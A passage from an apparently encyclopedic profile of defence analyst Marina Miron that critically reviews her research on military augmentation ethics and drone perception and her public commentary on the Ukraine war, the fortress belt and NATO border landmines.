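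Neither method shows what people would do. Almost anyone can agree in a survey that consent is important, but the same person may pressure a subordinate when an aircraft has to leave in an hour. *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* got a little closer to real decisions by giving experts short descriptions of cases with randomly varied details. If respondents approve of a drug that wears off and reject an otherwise identical one that does not, reversibility must have made the difference. Testing the nine principles this way would be a natural next step, since it would show which ones people give up first when they can't satisfy them all.

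### The Ministry of Defence's part

The UK Ministry of Defence may have paid for some of the augmentation research, but the evidence is indirect. *Testing a Bioethics Framework for Human Augmentation*, a specification from the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, called for experts in military ethics to test a framework that a contractor, Compass Ethics, was developing for the ministry. Dstl asked for a quantitative test with personnel of different branches and ranks, workshops on future scenarios with international experts, and a report by the end of March 2022. Its suggested test case was the use of drugs by serving personnel.

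Contracts Finder (2021), the government's procurement website, lists a £111,190 contract that the ministry awarded without competition to King's College London Business for October 2021 to March 2022. One of the notice's three attached files has "HA_Bioethics" in its name, and the subject and deadline match Dstl's specification. But the notice and the specification have different reference numbers, and neither names Miron or the 2025 paper. Miron and colleagues also describe the nine principles as their own earlier work, whereas Dstl attributed the framework to Compass Ethics. The two groups may have worked on it together, or the paper may have come from a later project.

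If the ministry did fund the study, this most likely influenced the research question. Dstl wanted principles "appropriate for making future decisions in UK Defence", which assumes there will be augmentation to decide about. Researchers working to that brief would ask how to govern the technology and have little reason to ask whether the armed forces should use it at all. Dstl also reserved a say in which personnel and experts the researchers consulted. It asked for a "wide cross section" of the forces, which 43 people can hardly provide.

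There is still a case for the arrangement, because outsiders can't easily survey serving personnel without the ministry's help, and Dstl wanted the framework to support a bioethics panel that would give it independent advice. The researchers also recommended changes to the principles rather than simply approving them. The funding is a reason to look elsewhere for critics of augmentation, but only a weak reason to distrust what the participants said.

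### Public attitudes to drones

Miron's other study in this field is *Public Drone Perception* (2023), which she wrote with Whetham, Auzanneau and Hill for the journal *Technology in Society*. Its subject matters to the armed forces and also to companies and officials who want to use drones for deliveries or inspections. They have worried that people will reject drones because the word makes them think of air strikes.

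Earlier research by others suggests that this worry is too simple. *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’* (Boucher, 2015) reports discussions with citizens about civil drones. Their views depended on the purpose of the flight and who was behind it, and they neither supported nor opposed drones in general. For example, people might welcome a small drone that a rescue team uses to look for a lost walker but object if a neighbour flies the same drone over their garden.

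PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, likewise found that support for drones depended on their purpose, how trustworthy the user was and how the researchers framed the subject. The choice of term, such as "uncrewed aerial vehicle" instead of "drone", made no difference.

These findings can't substitute for Miron's. They also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, anyone with a phone has been able to watch small, cheap drones kill soldiers. People may now find it harder to separate rescue drones from those that drop grenades, or they may have become used to both. Finding out would require surveys that repeat the same questions over several years. Survey answers are also a limited guide to behaviour, since someone who tells a researcher that police drones are unacceptable may never object to one overhead.

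Boucher also criticises research on "public acceptance" for treating the technology as fixed and trying to adjust the public to it. He would rather ask citizens what sort of drones they would find acceptable and have developers build those. Armed forces face the same choice with augmentation. They can ask personnel how to make a wakefulness drug acceptable to them, or they can ask what personnel want done about tiredness, in which case many might prefer more pilots.

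## Public analysis of the war in Ukraine and NATO's defence

Miron also explains the war in Ukraine to the general public in articles, interviews and podcasts. On 9 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion began, King's published her article *Will Putin's gamble lead to the revival of German military prowess?* (2022). Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had just promised the armed forces about €100 billion. Miron questioned how quickly this could make up for about thirty years of underfunding, and recalled an exercise in Norway where German soldiers used broomsticks in place of missing gun barrels. She asked whether the money would restore NATO's credibility, but made no prediction.

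Miron took a bolder position a year later in "Putin Should Have Known His Invasion Would Fail", an article listed in her King's College London biography. She and David Gioe published it in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 24 February 2023. Few outside observers had expected the invasion to fail. According to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study of what analysts got wrong, experts "grossly overestimated" the Russian military and expected a quick, decisive war. US intelligence agencies also expected a quick Russian victory, according to World Politics Review.

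On the same day as Gioe and Miron, Saradzhyan (2023) made the more modest claim in *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* that plenty of public evidence had pointed to a difficult invasion. This claim is easier to defend because a difficult war can still end in victory. But Putin could have learned things about his own army that foreign analysts could not, so it is fair to hold him to a higher standard than them.

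Miron has given at least three interviews to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. The earliest, *Defense analyst Marina Miron on Bakhmut battle* (2023), lasts three and a half minutes. She also reviewed the war's first year for the War Studies Podcast. In February 2024 the makers of The Globallist podcast (2024) flew to Berlin for "another" conversation with her. Around the same time, she discussed whether a peaceful resolution was possible on a King's podcast.

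DW has also interviewed her about the Middle East. According to DW's short summary of *What if the US joined the fight in the Israel-Iran conflict?* (18 June 2025), she said that joining Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear sites would involve US ground troops. Four days later, the United States bombed three nuclear sites without sending ground troops. The summary may omit a condition she attached, but the claim as reported was wrong.

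### Winter warfare

In November 2023 Miron wrote an article for The Conversation about the winter conditions that both armies claimed to be ready for. A month later, in Euronews' *Rats the size of AK-47s and grimy mud* (2023), she argued that winter favours whichever side has prepared best. Soldiers lying in trenches at minus 10 or 20 degrees can get hypothermia, bare trees give them nowhere to hide, and an army needs extra fuel and clothing just to survive. But both armies knew how to fight in winter, and the Second World War had seen major winter offensives. She thought shortages of ammunition and soldiers could be "more decisive" for Ukraine.

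Other analysts expected winter itself to favour one side. Frank Ledwidge argued in 2022, in The Conversation's *Ukraine war*, that winter would be bad for the Russian army. That December the Institute for the Study of War, quoted by RFE/RL, called winter "usually the best season for mechanized warfare in Ukraine" because vehicles can cross frozen ground. On that view, winter helps whichever side is attacking with armour. Miron's conclusion is less likely to be wrong than either of these, but it is also less informative, because one can say after almost any battle that the winner had prepared better.

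Events in the winter of 2023–24 mostly supported her view that a winter offensive was possible and that ammunition would matter. In late November a thaw turned fields to mud, and hard frost and blizzards followed within a day. *Winter attacks the frontline* (Ber and Żochowski, 2023), a report for the Polish think tank OSW, described small infantry fights with little support from artillery or armour. The exception was Avdiivka, which Russia captured in February 2024 while Ukraine was short of shells.

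The weather became more important as both armies came to depend on drones. Cold drains their batteries, ice weighs down their propellers, and fog hides their targets, which hampers an army that relies on drones to stop infantry. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that Russia timed several large assaults in October 2025 to coincide with bad weather. DW also interviewed Miron about some 300 Russian soldiers who had advanced on the city of Pokrovsk in thick fog. Her remarks to Euronews were about cold, cover and supplies, and would need updating to include the weather's effect on drones.

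### The fortress belt

In February 2024 Miron told the British newspaper iNews that Ukraine had failed to prepare defensive lines that could withstand a major Russian assault, King's College London reported. The Donetsk region is an exception. Ukraine retook a chain of cities there from pro-Russian forces in 2014 and has been fortifying them ever since, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2025*. This "fortress belt" runs for 50 kilometres, from Slovyansk in the north to Kostyantynivka in the south.

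When Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump in Alaska in August 2025, he demanded the whole Donetsk region, including the part his army had not captured. Thornton and Miron responded in The Conversation on 28 August with *Forcing Zelensky to hand Putin Ukraine's 'fortress belt'* (2025), which The African Mirror republished. They argued that if Ukraine agreed, it would amount to accepting overall defeat.

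Thornton and Miron describe two ways Russia has captured towns. It surrounded Mariupol and cut off its supplies. At Bakhmut, Soledar and Avdiivka, it closed in on three sides until the Ukrainians left by the remaining roads. They argue that it can do neither in the fortress belt, because minefields, anti-tank obstacles, artillery and drones protect the ground between the cities. They cite an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War that seizing the belt would probably take several years. They infer that Putin wanted to gain it by negotiation because he could not take it by force and Russia's economy could not withstand the delay. If Russia gained the belt, they expect that "great swaths" of Ukraine would rapidly fall across the open steppe to the west, perhaps as far as the river Dnipro.

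Other analysts agree that the fortress belt is valuable, though partly for a different reason. Thornton and Miron write that Kyiv can't rely on terrain and has to use towns as barriers. But Institute for the Study of War analysts, in *The Importance of Ukraine's Fortress Belt*, judge that the terrain there is well suited to defence, unlike the land to the west. The Atlantic Council adds that new defences further back would be weaker because Russia would hold the higher ground. An analyst from the Royal United Services Institute told BBC News in *Why Donetsk 'fortress belt' matters so much* (2025) that height helps an army direct its artillery and keep radio contact with its drones. These points make the case for keeping the belt stronger than Thornton and Miron made it.

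Their prediction of a rapid Russian advance is less convincing. They quote an unnamed Russian source for the claim that Kyiv has no other prepared lines behind the belt, and that source may have wanted the belt to look like the last obstacle. Open ground also exposes attackers to drones. OSW (2026) considers large offensives by either side almost certain to fail, because each can track the other's movements. Russia could still advance slowly across the steppe, from better positions than it has now.

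Supporters of a land-for-peace deal say that Ukraine must give up territory to end the war. They can accept everything above about the fortress belt's value and still argue that, if Russia will capture it eventually, Ukraine might do better to trade it for a ceasefire now and save the soldiers who would die defending it. In *Putin wants to capture Ukraine's crucial fortress belt without a fight*, the Ukrainian analyst Bielieskov concedes that fortified areas may not hold out indefinitely, but he expects Russia would have to sacrifice huge numbers of troops to take them.

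Thornton and Miron discussed such a deal in February 2026, while talks were under way in Abu Dhabi, in an article that Novaya Gazeta Europe republished as *Under pressure* (2026). They wrote that Ukraine would be trading land and defences "for the promise of peace". Russia had already broken its promises in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, under which Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, and the Minsk accords of 2014 and 2015 had not stopped it from invading.

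Ukraine's allies were offering guarantees in three stages. If Russia broke the ceasefire, it would first get a diplomatic warning and Ukraine could respond militarily. A mainly European coalition would act next, and the United States last. Thornton and Miron doubted that Western governments would commit troops that Moscow had called a "legitimate target". Washington had also reportedly made its part conditional on Russia getting the whole Donbas. Ukraine would therefore have to give up its defences there before finding out whether the guarantees worked.

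The article contains one clear error, a warning that Ukraine would probably lose the city of Donetsk if it lost Pokrovsk. Russia already occupies Donetsk. Thornton and Miron also compare the Donbas defences to France's Maginot Line, which the Germans bypassed in 1940 by going through Belgium. They feared that Russia would bypass Ukraine's line through negotiations. Russia has since tried to weaken the line from the air. By August 2026, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported, Russia was attacking the bridges, railways and roads that supply Slovyansk and Kramatorsk, and Ukrainian supply runs had become difficult even at night.

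Galeotti, a historian of Russia, wrote in The Spectator in 2025 that Putin's real aim was to subjugate Ukraine rather than to conquer territory. If so, the belt would not satisfy him, which supports Thornton and Miron. But Ukraine could then lose the belt without losing the war, as long as it kept an army and an independent government. In her work on counterinsurgency, Miron judges success by political aims, and by that test the claim in the 2025 headline that the handover "will lose it the war" goes too far. In the last line of the article, she and Thornton say only that Ukraine "may" lose.

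They were right that Russia could not take the belt quickly. Russia captured a further 10 per cent of the Donetsk region in the year to February 2026, bringing its share to 78 per cent, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *Four observations on the Russia-Ukraine war* (2026). At that rate, capturing the rest, which includes the best-defended cities, would take about two more years. Chatham House (2026) reported that talks were still deadlocked over territory in February.

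In mid-2026 the military analyst Michael Kofman saw no real chance of a Russian breakthrough in the foreseeable future, but thought it too early to say that Ukraine was winning, according to Arch Frontline's *The main danger not the Russian advance but the air terror*. In the Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine turns the tide of the war, where is it headed?*, Bielieskov explains why large offensives have become harder for both sides. The rest of Thornton and Miron's argument is untested because it concerns what would happen if Ukraine handed over the belt.

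### Landmines on NATO's border

Five weeks after the fortress belt article, Thornton and Miron wrote about fortifying NATO's border. Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had decided to leave the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, the kind a person's weight can set off. Anti-tank mines, which need the weight of a vehicle, remain legal. The five countries planned about 2,000 miles of mined areas facing Russia and its ally Belarus. In the article, which Novaya Gazeta Europe republished as *Undermining Putin* (2025), Thornton and Miron call anti-personnel mines "patently needed" and argue that mines can decide the outcome of wars.

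Thornton and Miron rely on two episodes from Ukraine. In February 2022 Ukrainian forces laid Soviet-era anti-tank mines in the path of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv, and the delay gave the Ukrainians time to set up firm defences. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine's offensive stopped in dense Russian minefields. NATO instructors had taught Ukrainian soldiers manoeuvre warfare, which depends on movement and surprise, but the soldiers could not move through the mines. Both armies turned to wearing each other down with artillery. Thornton and Miron add that drones can now lay mines far more efficiently than soldiers can by hand.

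The Kyiv episode does not support leaving the treaty, because the treaty allows anti-tank mines. The 2023 offensive is better evidence for leaving, since the Russians had laid both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and anti-personnel mines make it dangerous for soldiers to clear the anti-tank ones on foot. But mines alone did not stop that offensive. Ukraine's commander at the time, Valery Zaluzhny, said that technology prevented his army from massing for an attack, and drones were a large part of the reason. The effects of mines and drones are hard to separate, because a column that halts at a minefield is an easy target for drones.

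Critics object that anti-personnel mines kill civilians and stay dangerous long after a war. FairPlanet's *The silent return of landmines in Europe* describes Eastern European governments as putting strategy above humanitarian norms. Some of these borders have been mined before. Higgins recalled in The New York Times in July 2025 that people painstakingly dug up the Soviet bloc's border mines after the Cold War.

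Thornton and Miron report the humanitarian objection to mines but don't weigh it against the military benefit, which is surprising given Miron's work on military ethics. They mention "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time and which the Biden administration decided to send to Ukraine. These would reduce the danger after a war but could still harm civilians during it.

Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty (Newser, 2025). Its border is short and Arctic, so it may need mines less. The same could be true of parts of the other borders. Delval and Rogers (2025) link Russia's emphasis on defensive mines to its flat, open land in the west in *Legality and Reality*. An attacker has fewer routes through the forests and lakes along much of Finland's border, so a few well-placed minefields might be enough there. The war in Ukraine can't show whether this is so,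 and Russia has not invaded any of the five countries.

### The Baltic states and sub-threshold activity

Minefields do not protect against sub-threshold activity such as sabotage or drone incursions. In September 2025, weeks before the landmine article, Polish forces shot down suspected Russian drones in Polish airspace. Romania and Estonia then reported similar violations, and drone sightings disrupted Danish airports, according to Finabel (2025), a European army cooperation body. Russia denied responsibility.

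In 2025, Miron published an academic article with Gioe and Ozawa, *Reassessing NATO's deterrence and defence posture in the Baltics*. In its subtitle they call for "rebalancing strategic priorities to counter Russian hybrid aggression". Hybrid aggression mixes military and non-military pressure. A companion article, *Divergent Frontiers*, contrasts Russia's strategic culture towards Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania with its strategic culture towards Ukraine. Strategic culture is the set of beliefs and habits, often rooted in history, that shapes how a state's leaders think about using force. King's College London lists both articles.

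Russian leaders might treat Ukraine and the Baltic states differently. Putin has publicly claimed that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, which he does not say of Estonians. If he believes this, he might take risks for Kyiv that he would not take for Tallinn, and the invasion of Ukraine would then be a poor guide to what Russia will do in the Baltic states.

NATO membership could explain the same difference, since attacking Estonia would risk war with the United States. If Russian leaders have little wish to conquer the Baltic states, NATO can safely shift money and attention from defending against invasion to preventing sabotage. But if Russia limits itself to sabotage because of NATO's troops, reducing them could invite worse attacks. Russia did not invade the Baltic states between 1991 and 2004, before they joined NATO, which is some evidence for the cultural explanation, though its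 army was weak in those years.

Western planners had concentrated on invasion. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) recounts how researchers at RAND, an American think tank, spent years running wargames mostly about defending the Baltic states. High estimates of Russian strength also led NATO to decide in the late 2010s to station more troops there, according to World Politics Review. The Russian army's failures in 2022 suggest those estimates were too high, which is a reason to rebalance that planning, though a weaker one now that Russia has had several years to adapt and rebuild.

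Miron's landmine article with Thornton is about a ground invasion, which such a rebalancing would presumably make a lower priority. The two recommendations are compatible if mines let NATO hold the border with fewer soldiers, which would free money for air defence against drones and for protecting power lines and undersea cables.
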